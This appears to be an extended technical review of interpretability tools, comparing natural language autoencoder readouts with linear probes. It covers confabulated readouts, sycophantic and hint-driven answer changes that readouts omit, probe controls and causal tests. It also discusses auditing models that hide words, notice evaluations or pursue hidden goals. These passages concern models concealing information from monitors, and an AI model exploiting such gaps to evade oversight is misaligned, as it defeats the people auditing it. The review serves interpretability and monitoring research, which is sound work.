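NLA readouts contain many false statements about the input, a problem Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call confabulation. Given a passage on Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 verbalizer named a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention. About 64 percent of its claims about themes were accurate, compared with 28 percent of those about named entities and 24 percent of those about details. Most of the false claims were related to the text. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning, even as the FVE rose.

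True claims tended to recur in the readouts of neighboring tokens, and deleting them worsened reconstruction more than deleting false ones did. Both tendencies are too noisy to use for checking any single claim, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for repeated themes in NLA output and confirm anything important by other means.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested 1,517 specific claims from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA by changing each one to a false alternative and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. It became clearly worse for only about 2 percent of the claims. That figure is a lower bound, because the test misses many facts that the activation encodes. Paraphrasing the readout had little effect on reconstruction, but masking its content words made reconstruction much worse, so reconstruction seems to rely on the readout's general meaning.

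Part of the problem lies in the activations, from which Dingeto's probes recovered specific facts only about a third as accurately as the gist. Dingeto distinguishes a storage gap, where the activation lacks the fact, from a readout gap, where the activation contains the fact but the verbalizer omits it, and only a readout gap is a reason to prefer a probe.

The post *Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward* examines readouts from an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B. A language model judged about 90 percent of the names, numbers and quotations in them to be unsupported by the input. Yet replacing all of these details with others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219, while rewriting the topics and styles lowered it by only 0.072. This seems to contradict Dingeto about what the reconstructor uses, but the two results are compatible if the details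 in a readout are redundant. Changing one false name would then leave others that indicate the right theme, whereas changing them all would remove the theme.

The post also describes a partial fix, which adds a reward for names and numbers that occur in the source text. Over 800 training steps, the share of names and numbers that occurred in the source rose from 0.124 to 0.417, while the FVE barely changed, from 0.413 to 0.419. Readouts with very different accuracy can evidently reconstruct activations about equally well. But this reward favors repeating the input, so it can't improve the reliability of claims about the model's own processing.

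Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. For example, a verbalizer might write "cricket" whenever the activation encodes tennis, and "tennis" whenever it encodes cricket. If the reconstructor learns to swap the words back, the FVE stays the same, but a human reader gets the wrong sport every time. Dingeto found private codes of this sort in small artificial models, but they seem to be a minor problem in the released NLAs. A reconstructor from the Gemma NLA had never trained with the Qwen verbalizer, yet it was about as good as Qwen's own at using Qwen's readouts to tell true accounts of a conversation from false ones.

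### How the starting text shapes the readouts

The objective doesn't specifically favor true statements, so an NLA's claims depend heavily on the descriptions that Claude writes for the warm start. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which an NLA that started from implausible descriptions reached nearly the same reconstruction quality as a normal one but made only about a tenth as many plausible claims.

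The NLAs in that experiment read activations from Qwen2.5-7B. For one of them, Claude was told to make every statement false, though it usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly. After reinforcement learning, this NLA had an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal one, but only 0.7 percent of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6 percent for the normal one. Even the normal NLA had become less accurate during training, with its share of plausible claims falling from 21 percent after the warm start to 7.6 percent.

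In another run, every description in the starting text ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage, and reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps. The sentence was the same in every readout, so it used up tokens without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart. False details that vary with the input can still help, because they can point to the right theme.

These results come from one small model and a fifth of the usual number of training documents. The Opus 4.6 NLA was far more accurate, though its FVE was lower, at about 0.61.

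### Whether social pressure changed an answer

An open-ended readout may be accurate without addressing the auditor's question. Bai collected stories written by Qwen2.5-7B and had GPT-5.4 mini write questions about them, such as whether the lighthouse in a story was old. The readouts for the story prompts left more than 95 percent of these questions unaddressed. When a language model instead extracted the predictions the readouts did contain, 60.8 percent of them matched the story.

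A probe could help show whether such an omission is a storage gap or a readout gap. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* (August 2026), Sood compared probes with the released NLAs of a Qwen model and a Gemma model. The target model answered every question twice, once normally and once with an influence added to the prompt, such as a short biography of a user who preferred option C, a claim that most people had chosen C, or four other questions that all had the same letter as their answer. Sood counted the model as swayed if its answer changed to the option the influence favored.

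Most of the questions came from international opinion surveys. Sood excluded questions with a correct answer, because a model that switches to the right answer may have just corrected a mistake. Depending on the kind of influence, Qwen was swayed in 12 to 23 percent of trials and Gemma in 6 to 9 percent.

The verbalizer received only the activation at the last token of the influenced prompt. Sood then tried to predict from the readout which option the influence favored, which option the model chose, and whether the influence had changed the choice. Each prediction used a bag-of-words classifier, which considers the words and word pairs in a text but ignores their order. Sood trained it on some questions and tested it on others.

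The readouts revealed the chosen answer almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The direction of the influence was also easy to recover, at 0.81 or better where Sood could measure it. But on whether the influence had changed the answer, the classifier scored only 0.577 to 0.601, where guessing gives 0.5. Sood compared these scores with those of linear probes and with those of a classifier that received only the model's answer:

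| Influence | Readout | Answer alone | Probe, one dimension | Probe, full activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's biography and preference | 0.601 | 0.616 | 0.490 | 0.683 |
| "Most people chose C" | 0.577 | 0.579 | 0.765 | 0.859 |

The readout predicted sway no better than the model's answer did. The answer predicts sway a little because a swayed model always chooses the favored option. The probe did better than the readout on every dataset, by 0.06 to 0.28. For the claim about what most people chose, a single dimension of the activation was more informative than the whole readout, so a storage gap is an unlikely explanation there. The evidence against a storage gap is weaker for the biographies, where the probe's lead was small and a single dimension was useless.

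The result was different on a sycophancy dataset in which a user states an opinion before asking about it. Both models were swayed in 47 percent of trials, and the classifier predicted from the readouts whether the model had been swayed with an AUROC of 0.829 to 0.920. The readouts are therefore sometimes informative about sway, although this task may be easier because the dataset has only 32 distinct claims and its trials share a lot of wording.

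### The appended-sentence test

Sood suspected that the verbalizer omits the effect of the influence because reporting it doesn't help reconstruction. If so, adding the missing fact to a readout shouldn't help the reconstructor. Sood made four versions of each of 200 readouts per model:

1. the original readout
2. the readout plus a sentence stating that the user's opinion had moved the model
3. the readout plus a sentence stating that the model had reached its own conclusion
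4. the readout plus an unrelated sentence of similar length

The reconstructor rebuilt the activation from each version, and Sood measured how close it came to the original after subtracting the average activation. In each trial, only one of the second and third versions is true. If the fact were useful for reconstruction, the true sentence should have produced a closer reconstruction than both the false sentence and the unrelated one. It did no better than the false sentence, and both did worse than the unrelated one.

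This result is as expected from the three-entry example for a fact that accounts for a tiny share of the variance. But the test used the sycophancy questions, where the readouts already contained a good deal of information about sway, so the added sentence may have been redundant. That information was missing from the readouts for the survey questions, which were not tested. The added sentence was also unlike the reconstructor's training text, and 200 readouts may be too few to detect a very small benefit. Sood concludes that no prompt or verbalizer should be able to recover the fact under this training objective, but the test can't show that.

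The audit scored the readouts with a bag-of-words classifier, which can miss meaning that depends on word order or inference, so a careful human reader might get more from them. The probe had the advantage of training on activations labeled with the exact fact in question, while the verbalizer never received the question. But the classifier also had those labels, so the comparison is fairer than one between a trained probe and an untrained reader. Sood doesn't claim that probes are better monitors in general. The audit is also one researcher's post and covers two fairly small NLAs, not the larger ones.

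Sood avoided using a language model as the judge because it can miss even an obvious difference between readouts. To test this, Sood inserted a unique word only into readouts from swayed trials, then showed a language model pairs of readouts and asked which one came from the swayed trial. It was right 43 percent of the time for Qwen and 70.5 percent for Gemma, although looking for the word would have given a perfect score. Many other NLA evaluations rely on such judges, so when a judge finds nothing in a readout, it may have missed something.

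### Hints that change an answer

Denamganaï found a similar gap using multiple-choice questions with correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B had to reply with a single letter, first without a hint and then with one, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. For each case in which the hint changed the model's answer, Denamganaï made a matching case in which the same hint pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. The model's answer matches the hint in both cases, so you can't tell from the text alone whether the hint made a difference.

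Linear probes could often tell the two apart. On two sets of questions, their AUROCs were 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. The 465 Qwen readouts and 630 Gemma readouts from the same token described the question and the fact that an answer was due, but none mentioned a hint. Language models and other automatic readers that tried to identify the cause from the readouts did little better than with readouts from other questions.

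The hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, so a probe that detected wrong options might appear to detect the effect of the hint. To check for this, Denamganaï also tested questions that the model got wrong with or without the hint. Qwen's probe scored 0.84 on one such set, with a wide 95 percent interval of 0.67 to 0.96. However, Denamganaï had chosen the token where the probe worked best, and the readouts at other tokens might have mentioned the hint.

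Probes didn't do better at everything. Denamganaï also tested whether an NLA could distinguish a true account of a conversation from versions with one or two altered facts. A language model using Qwen's readouts closed only 12 percent of the gap between its baseline and a perfect score, compared with over 90 percent when it had the conversation itself. A general-purpose linear probe closed 17 percent, but when Denamganaï reworded the true account, it closed only 5 percent, which was not significantly better than zero. The probe was trained to capture the overall meaning of conversations, not these particular facts, so this result is little evidence of how a probe trained with labels for the fact in question would do.

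Bazzani and Mossing ran a hint test on Qwen3-8B and found that the NLA's score stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. As support, they cite *Would this change your answer?*, in which NLA readouts didn't help an AI agent predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behavior. Those readouts usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6 percent of the edits that mattered. Sood's and Denamganaï's probes show that such information can be present when readouts omit it, at least in other models. A probe on Qwen3-8B's activations would help settle whether the information is missing from the activations or only from the readouts.

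### Intermediate steps in a calculation

NLAs would let people monitor reasoning that a model never writes down if they could reveal the steps between a question and an answer. Bazzani and Mossing tested this with 4,913 math problems that Qwen3-8B had to answer immediately. They took five readouts from the activation just before the answer, and a language model judged whether any of them named a plausible method, such as Vieta's formulas. The score rose sharply early in NLA training, then declined while reconstruction continued to improve. They think a longer-trained verbalizer may replace information about the method with details that help reconstruction more. Scores for identifying a book's period followed the same pattern.

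A readout that names a plausible method is weak evidence that the model used it, because the verbalizer can infer the usual method from the type of problem. A related evaluation, which Bazzani and Mossing compare with their own, gave about 900 competition problems to a Qwen, a Gemma and a Llama model and examined the readouts more closely. In one of the best cases, the problem was to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). Gemma's readout included the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2. Readouts this coherent were rare, though more common when the model's answer was correct. Even in these cases, the verbalizer could have reconstructed the steps from its best guess at the problem and the answer.

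Researchers can test whether a step mentioned in a readout affects the answer by editing the readout. The reconstructor converts the original and edited readouts into vectors, and researchers add the difference between them to the target model's activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method on a couplet that Opus 4.6 was about to end with "rabbit". When they replaced the rabbit theme in the readout with a mouse theme, the model changed its rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

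The same method was much less convincing on the math problems. One problem asked for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. Gemma answered 561, and its readout referred to Carmichael numbers, of which 561 is the smallest. When the researchers replaced that idea with the correct one, Gemma answered 6, which is right. But across 65 promising cases, such edits corrected 11 answers, while vectors from other problems chosen at random corrected 10. Almost any disturbance of the activation seems to have worked about as well as fixing the supposed mistake.

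## What a successful probe shows

Sood's probes could predict which answers had changed under social pressure, so the activations contained a trace of the change. It is easy to go a step further and say that the model knew its answer had changed. Saying that a model knows something because a probe can predict it combines four claims, and each requires different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
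|---|---|
| The label is predictable from the activation. | The probe beats the share of the most common label on held-out cases. |
| The target model put the information there. | The same probe does worse on activations from a model that lacks the information but processed the same text. |
| The model uses the information. | Changing that part of the activation changes the output, and similar changes elsewhere don't. |
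| The probe will work on new data. | The probe stays accurate on cases that differ from its training data in the ways future cases will. |

A probe can meet the first requirement and none of the others. Suppose every cricket fan in a dataset, and nobody else, is called Aziz. A probe could then predict cricket fandom perfectly from any model whose activations encode names, even one that has never processed a text about cricket. The model's output wouldn't depend on a link between the name and cricket, and the probe would fail on a cricket fan called Smith.

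### Random labels as a control

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorizing. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model whose vector for a word depends on the surrounding sentence. Their probe assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun or adverb. Many words nearly always have the same tag, so a probe can do well by recognizing the word and remembering its tag, without relying on anything ELMo learned about grammar.

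Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it keeps wherever it appears. If "cat" happens to draw "adverb", then "adverb" is the right answer for every "cat". Grammar is no help with this, so the probe has to identify each word and memorize its tag. Hewitt and Liang then define:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

| Probe | Activations | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
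|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

At layer 1, the two probes are almost equally accurate on real tags. But the neural network also reached nearly 93 percent accuracy on arbitrarily assigned tags, so its 97.3 percent accuracy on real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only a tenth of a point. ELMo's layer 1 gives higher accuracy than layer 2 but lower selectivity, probably because word identity is harder to read from layer 2, so the probe has to rely more on grammar.

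The last row is a different kind of control, in which a network with random weights is applied to ELMo's basic word vectors. A linear probe still reached 96.3 percent, so most of the 97.2 percent doesn't depend on what ELMo learned about context.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task's random tags don't behave like language. In English, "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but its random tag never changes, so the best strategy is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.5 percent on random tags, which made it look like the least selective of those tested, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The score on random tags depends partly on how clearly the activations encode word identity, so it doesn't measure the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with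 Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs many examples or complicated weights scores worse on this measure, even if it ends up accurate.

A good control also has to preserve any shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a state copied from a model's written reasoning will lead the model to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat the control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B, so position can't explain their success.

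### The missing control in PersonaQA

Memorization is less of a concern in PersonaQA because the 40 test people don't appear in the probe's training set, but a control with random labels would still be useful. If Li and colleagues shuffled the sports among the 160 training people and refitted the probe, its new score would show how much of the original 25 percent accuracy comes from label frequency, which is the main unknown in interpreting that result.

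A control with shuffled labels can't rule out that a probe relies on clues in people's names. If people with similar names tend to come from the same country, the probe could correctly predict a test person's country from an activation that encodes only the name.

Li and colleagues don't report a control that fits the same probe, with the same names and labels, to activations from a Llama that never learned about these people. They ran this comparison only for the verbalizers. The control probe's score would reflect label frequencies and any clues in the names, so the real probe's lead over it would estimate what the target model contributed. Li and colleagues argue that the probe's answers are more likely to come from the activations than from the probe itself. That is reasonable for such a simple classifier, but it doesn't show whether the activations supplied the facts or only the names.

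The control's score could change the conclusion. If the control scored 10 percent, the target's contribution would be 15 points, give or take about 7, and the activations would clearly encode the attributes. If it scored 22 percent, the contribution would be 3 points, give or take about 8, which would not be evidence that they do. These margins treat the 240 answers as independent, so the true margins would be somewhat wider.

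An ordinary Llama isn't a perfect control, because it wasn't trained on the invented names and may encode them less distinctly. A better control would be a second copy trained on the same people with their attributes reassigned, so that it had the same exposure to the names but associated them with different facts. Li and colleagues trained such pairs on the original and shuffled datasets, and in a footnote they compare the shuffling to Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. But those datasets are too small to train a probe on.

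### Probes on another model's activations

Another way to find out whether information is specific to the target is to give a second model the same text and fit a probe to its activations. If that probe predicts the target's behavior equally well, the information was probably available from the text.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether linear probes could predict if a model was about to answer correctly. They gave factual and mathematical questions to Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and recorded which answers were right. They fitted the probes to the activation at the last token of each question, before the model had written anything. To predict Gemma's correctness, for example, a probe could use activations from Gemma itself, another chat model or a text-embedding model. In a further test, they added the larger Qwen3-32B.

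On the full test sets, probes trained on a model's own activations had no reliable advantage in predicting that model's correctness. Only Gemma's probe did better than the alternatives on factual questions, and Gemma's activations were usually also the best for predicting the other models' correctness. This suggests that Gemma has better representations in general rather than special information about itself.

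Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was masking an effect. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematical ones, so if Llama's activations indicate that Llama will succeed, predicting that Gemma will too is usually correct. They therefore scored the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They did not retrain the probes on those questions, because a probe could then have scored well by predicting the other model's result and reversing it.

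These are the AUROC of the own-model probe minus that of the best other-model probe, averaged over layers:

| Target model | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, all questions | HotpotQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
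| Qwen3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

The advantage on disagreements was statistically significant for all four models on two datasets of factual knowledge, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but only for Llama on a third, Mintaka. There was no advantage in mathematics. On GSM1K, a set of school-level word problems, the best other-model probe led by 0.09 to 0.145 for the three smaller models when each probe used its best layer, although each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems.

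Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success on a factual question depends on what a particular model remembers, while the difficulty of a math problem lies in the problem itself. The results by layer fit this explanation. On factual questions, the advantage was close to zero in early layers and became reliably positive from around layer 10 to 15, where they would expect a model to be retrieving facts.

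The factual advantage is good evidence of privileged information, but it is small. Ashuach and colleagues also express each difference as a share of the gap between the other-model probe's score and a perfect score. For Gemma on TriviaQA that share is 6.8 percent, which implies an AUROC of about 0.50 for the other-model probe, no better than guessing, and about 0.53 for Gemma's own probe, barely better than guessing.

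Scoring only the disagreements also puts the other-model probe at a disadvantage. Llama and Gemma have opposite results on every question in this set, so whenever Llama's activations correctly indicate that Llama will succeed, they point to the wrong answer for Gemma. Part of the gap may therefore come from information about Llama lowering the other-model probe's score, rather than from information about Gemma raising the score of the probe trained on Gemma's own activations. Either way, the activations contain some model-specific information. In these tests, though, using the target's own activations gave almost no advantage in predicting errors on ordinary questions.

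Much of the signal also seems to come from familiar topics. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, probes kept 54 to 75 percent of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets but fell to chance on GSM1K. A successful correctness probe may therefore be detecting that a question is about a well-known person, which helps predict whether the answer is right but doesn't show that the model encodes the answer's correctness.

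### Information a linear probe can miss

A probe's failure is also ambiguous, because the activation may encode the label in a way that a weighted sum can't recover. Suppose an activation has two entries, each 1 or −1, and the label is cricket when they match and tennis when they differ. No straight line separates (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from (1, −1) and (−1, 1), but a small neural network could easily learn the rule.

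Hewitt and Liang found a possible case of this in ELMo. They trained probes to predict which word each word in a sentence depends on. A neural network was right 92.3 percent of the time, compared with 89.0 percent for a bilinear probe, the closest equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words. However, the neural network did even better on the random version of the task, so its extra accuracy could reflect memorization. Even after they tuned the probes for selectivity, the most accurate ones were neural networks, so they concluded that some information about sentence structure isn't available to a bilinear probe.

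Linear probes can fail even when every concept has its own direction. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, study superposition, where a model represents more concepts than its activations have entries. Each active concept adds its own vector to the activation, but the vectors overlap. For example, let "likes cricket" add (1, 0), "is French" add (0, 1) and "likes jazz" add (2, −1), and suppose that every person has exactly two of these traits:

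| Traits | Activation | Likes cricket? |
|---|---|---|
| Cricket and French | (1, 1) | Yes |
| French and jazz | (2, 0) | No |
| Cricket and jazz | (3, −1) | Yes |

The three activations are all different, so someone who knows the three vectors can always work out the traits. But the activations lie on a straight line with the "no" in the middle, so no linear probe can classify all three correctly. A probe trained only on the first two rows would classify both correctly but confidently misclassify the third, because (3, −1) is even further from (1, 1) than (2, 0) is.

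More entries reduce the overlap, but a linear reader needs far more of them. If k of N possible concepts are active at once, the number of entries required grows roughly as follows:

nonlinear recovery: k × ln(N/k)

linear recovery: (k²/ln k) × ln(N/k)

For a million concepts with 100 active, the two formulas give about 920 and 20,000 entries. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries per activation, enough for the first and far too few for the second. The formulas leave out constant factors, so they give only orders of magnitude. They also concern recovering the concepts in general, so a linear probe may still easily read a prominent one.

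Barin-Pacela and colleagues confirmed the problem using artificial data in which the test set combined concepts in new ways. With up to 500 concepts, a method that learned the concepts' directions and then searched for the few that best explained each activation was 92 percent accurate, compared with 83 percent for a linear probe. With more concepts, the method had trouble learning the directions and fell behind the probe. On eight real text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, the two were almost equal, at 95.8 and 95.6 percent. Those tasks don't hold back any combinations of concepts from training, so it remains unclear how often superposition causes linear probes to fail on real text.

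In practice, a shortage of labels may matter more. Consider the simple probe that subtracts one label's average activation from the other's. If the true averages are D standard deviations apart, the activation has d entries with independent noise, and there are n examples of each label, its accuracy is approximately:

Φ(D² / (2√(D² + 2d/n)))

Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the given value. With D = 4 and d = 4,096, the probe is right 98 percent of the time given unlimited examples, 95 percent with 1,000 examples per label, and only 64 percent with 16 per label. The PersonaQA probe had about 16 people per label. It probably lost less accuracy than this, because real activations vary mostly along fewer directions and penalties on the weights help. Still, a fact that is easy to read with enough labeled examples can look almost absent with this few.

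The probe may also read the wrong layer or token. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes easily identify the input token in the earliest layers, become less accurate in later ones, partly recover further on, and get worse again near the output. Probing a single layer can therefore make it look as if a model has lost information that is recoverable from another layer. Li and colleagues probed one token at one layer, so they would have missed a favorite sport that the target model retrieved later.

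### When the data changes

Held-out examples from the same dataset are an easy test of generalization, since they tend to share its quirks. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a well-known case in which early probes trained to tell true statements from false ones failed on statements containing "not". The probes may have detected something that merely accompanied truth in the training data, such as whether a statement joins two ideas that often occur together. Both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" do this, though only the first is true.

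Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and found that they could be reused without refitting on chat and reasoning models derived from those models. The probes' advantage over a text-only classifier varied with the test set. It was 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC on XSTest, which contains safe prompts with alarming words, and 0.03 to 0.20 on OR-Bench. On OR-Bench, the probes also flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so they were evidently responding in part to how a prompt sounds.

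When a probe stops working, the activations may still contain the information it was trained to find. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examined probes that predict whether a model's output is correct. Probes trained on one kind of task did poorly on others, especially those with long answers, but new probes trained on each task worked well. The activations still distinguished correct outputs from incorrect ones, but along a different direction. A probe that fails for this reason can be fixed with labels from the new task, but not with more labels from the old one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) likewise reports that activation probes struggle with long inputs and conversations of several turns, which are both common in real use.

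Some probes are less fragile. *Legible Failures* (2026) used probes to detect when a model had mixed up which person in a prompt had which obligation. Without refitting, the probes were a better indicator of these mix-ups than the models' own confidence on all six models tested when the researchers introduced new vocabulary, new distracting text or a new amount of interfering information. The probes' average lead was 0.100 (95 percent interval 0.065 to 0.136). Outside those three tests, the probe for OLMoE-1B-7B, which initially had the smallest lead, fell behind the model's confidence. The three tests made controlled changes to one artificial task, which is a much milder challenge than moving from short prompts to long conversations.

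### Removing or adding the probe's direction

To find out whether a model uses what a probe reads, researchers can change the activation and let the model continue from there. For a probe that separates two labels, let w be the first label's weights minus the second's. The usual changes to an activation h are:

remove: h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) × w

add: h′ = h + α × w/‖w‖

For the toy probe that told cricket from tennis, w is (2, −1.5). With h = (2, 1), w·h is 2.5 and ‖w‖² is 6.25, so removal gives h′ = (1.2, 1.6). Removal makes w·h′ zero for every activation, so the probe always gives the same answer. If the model also becomes less likely to write "cricket" when someone asks about the person's favorite sport, it was using that direction. In the other formula, α sets how far to move the activation toward cricket.

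A removal test needs two checks. Another direction may carry the same information, so researchers should fit a new probe after the removal and confirm that it fails. Removing any direction can also disrupt the model, so they should compare the effect with that of removing random directions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of test to the "amnesic probing" of Elazar and colleagues (2021), who found that a probe's accuracy need not match how much the model depends on the property.

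A model may not use the information that a probe can decode from it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny models to complete strings such as "([{}])", where each closing bracket has to match the most recent open one. A probe could estimate how many brackets were open, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, but removing that information had no effect on accuracy. By contrast, blocking the model's attention to the bracket it had to match reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 points, compared with 1 point for blocking attention to a random position.

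A removal test shows only whether the model needs the information at the place where the researchers removed it, so this result doesn't prove that the model ignores the number of open brackets. In a further experiment, Sharma and colleagues changed the vectors that attention uses to choose a position and found that the probed directions did help guide attention.

Tiwari and colleagues studied a truth probe whose direction does affect the model's output, using Gemma-2-9B instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activation into learned features, then ranked the features in two ways, by how closely they matched the probe's direction and by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing 16 to 54 shared features changed 13 to 27 percent of the answers. Removing the same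 number of features from the probe ranking alone changed 6 percent, and removing random features changed 1 percent.

The shared features were chosen partly because the answer was sensitive to them, so a larger effect was to be expected. Choosing the features on half of the data and testing them on the other half narrowed the gap to 12.2 against 8.5 percent. The model seems to use some of what the probe reads, but the probe's largest weights are a poor guide to which part it uses.

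How much a feature seems to matter also depends on which outcome is measured. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, gave GPT-2 short prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and found features that responded strongly to particular names. Removing such features weakened the model's preference for the right name, but with fifteen removed it still chose correctly on 98 percent of prompts. If only wrong answers had been counted, the features would have seemed to hardly matter.

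Models can also use information that a probe can barely recover. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, changing middle-layer activations at the objects' positions affected the answer, although linear probes could recover little about the count from those activations. In the final layer, the count was easy to decode from the same positions, but changing the activations there no longer affected the answer.

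Adding a direction to the activation tests whether the model can respond to the information. In *Legible Failures*, researchers pushed the activation toward the probe's answer when it differed from the model's, and accuracy improved on all eight models they tried. Such results need a comparison with random pushes of the same size, since random vectors corrected nearly as many math answers as edited NLA readouts did. Even a successful push doesn't show that the model used the information to reach its original answer.

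## The argument for probes when the target is known in advance

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. This is a serious limitation for an auditor exploring an unfamiliar model, but it matters much less to an auditor with a specific question. A target is known in advance when the researcher knows the question, can list the possible answers, and has activations labeled with the correct ones.

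| What the researcher is looking for | Question known | Answers known | Labeled examples exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented person's favorite sport | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the model treats a prompt as a test | Yes | Yes | Only indirect ones |
| A word the model has learned to hide | Yes | No | No |
| A goal nobody suspects | No | No | No |

The favorite sport meets all three conditions because Li and colleagues invented the people. They chose the labels and could look up the right one for every name.

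An auditor looking for a model's hidden word knows what to ask, but the answer could be almost any noun. Karvonen and colleagues could still ask an oracle. Bersia and Gaintseva could use probes because they had models hiding five different words and knew which word each one hid. Another auditor may have only one suspect model. If that model always hides "leaf", all its activations have the same label, and a classifier needs at least two labels to learn anything.

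The question of whether a model thinks it is being tested falls in between. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* puts this question to an oracle, which needs no labeled examples to answer it. A probe does need them. Researchers can label where a prompt came from, but that label may not match how the model represents the prompt.

### From the conditions to the conclusion

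The argument for the probe goes like this:

1. The researcher has the question, the possible answers and labeled examples.
2. A small probe has little knowledge of its own, so its correct answers probably come from the activations.
3. The researcher can measure the probe's error rate on held-out cases.
4. Those cases resemble the ones that matter.
5. A probe is therefore a better instrument for this question than a verbalizer.

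This argument does not depend on probes being more accurate than verbalizers. In the 2026 version of their paper, Li and colleagues report similar accuracy for both, and they prefer the probe because its answers are more likely to come from the activations.

Being able to measure a probe's error rate isn't enough reason to prefer it, because a researcher with labeled cases can measure a verbalizer's error rate too. The choice also depends on which method does better on those cases, what resources each one requires, and whether it matters where the answers come from.

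### Labels for real secrets

Auditors usually don't have labeled examples of the most important things a model hides. If they had examples of a model pursuing a hidden goal, for instance, they would already have caught it.

A few positive examples may be enough to train a probe. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* tested probes for spam and honesty trained on very few positive examples and thousands of negative ones. With one to ten positives, using many negatives worked better on average than using equal numbers of each. Adding positives generated by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many made the probes worse.

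The benefit of extra negatives has a limit, which is easiest to see in a probe that subtracts the average negative activation from the average positive one. The variance of the noise in that difference is proportional to:

1/n₊ + 1/n₋

Here n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With ten of each, the sum 1/n₊ + 1/n₋ is 0.2. With ten positives and 1,000 negatives it is 0.101, and no number of negatives can bring it below 0.1, the value for 20 of each. For an idealized activation with 4,096 independently noisy entries, where the averages for the two labels are four standard deviations apart, ten examples of each label give an accuracy of about 61 percent. Adding unlimited negatives raises it only to 65 percent. Probes usually do better on real activations, but the number of positives still limits their accuracy.

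These methods help with rare problems that people can recognize. For a secret that nobody has detected yet, researchers have to build substitute examples. They may also need substitutes for ordinary problems when privacy rules keep them from using real data. The podcast Latent Space describes an interpretability-based detector of personal data at Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. Its developers could not train it on real customers' personal data, so they used synthetic examples and needed the detector to work on real data in both English and Japanese.

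### Labels that teach the wrong concept

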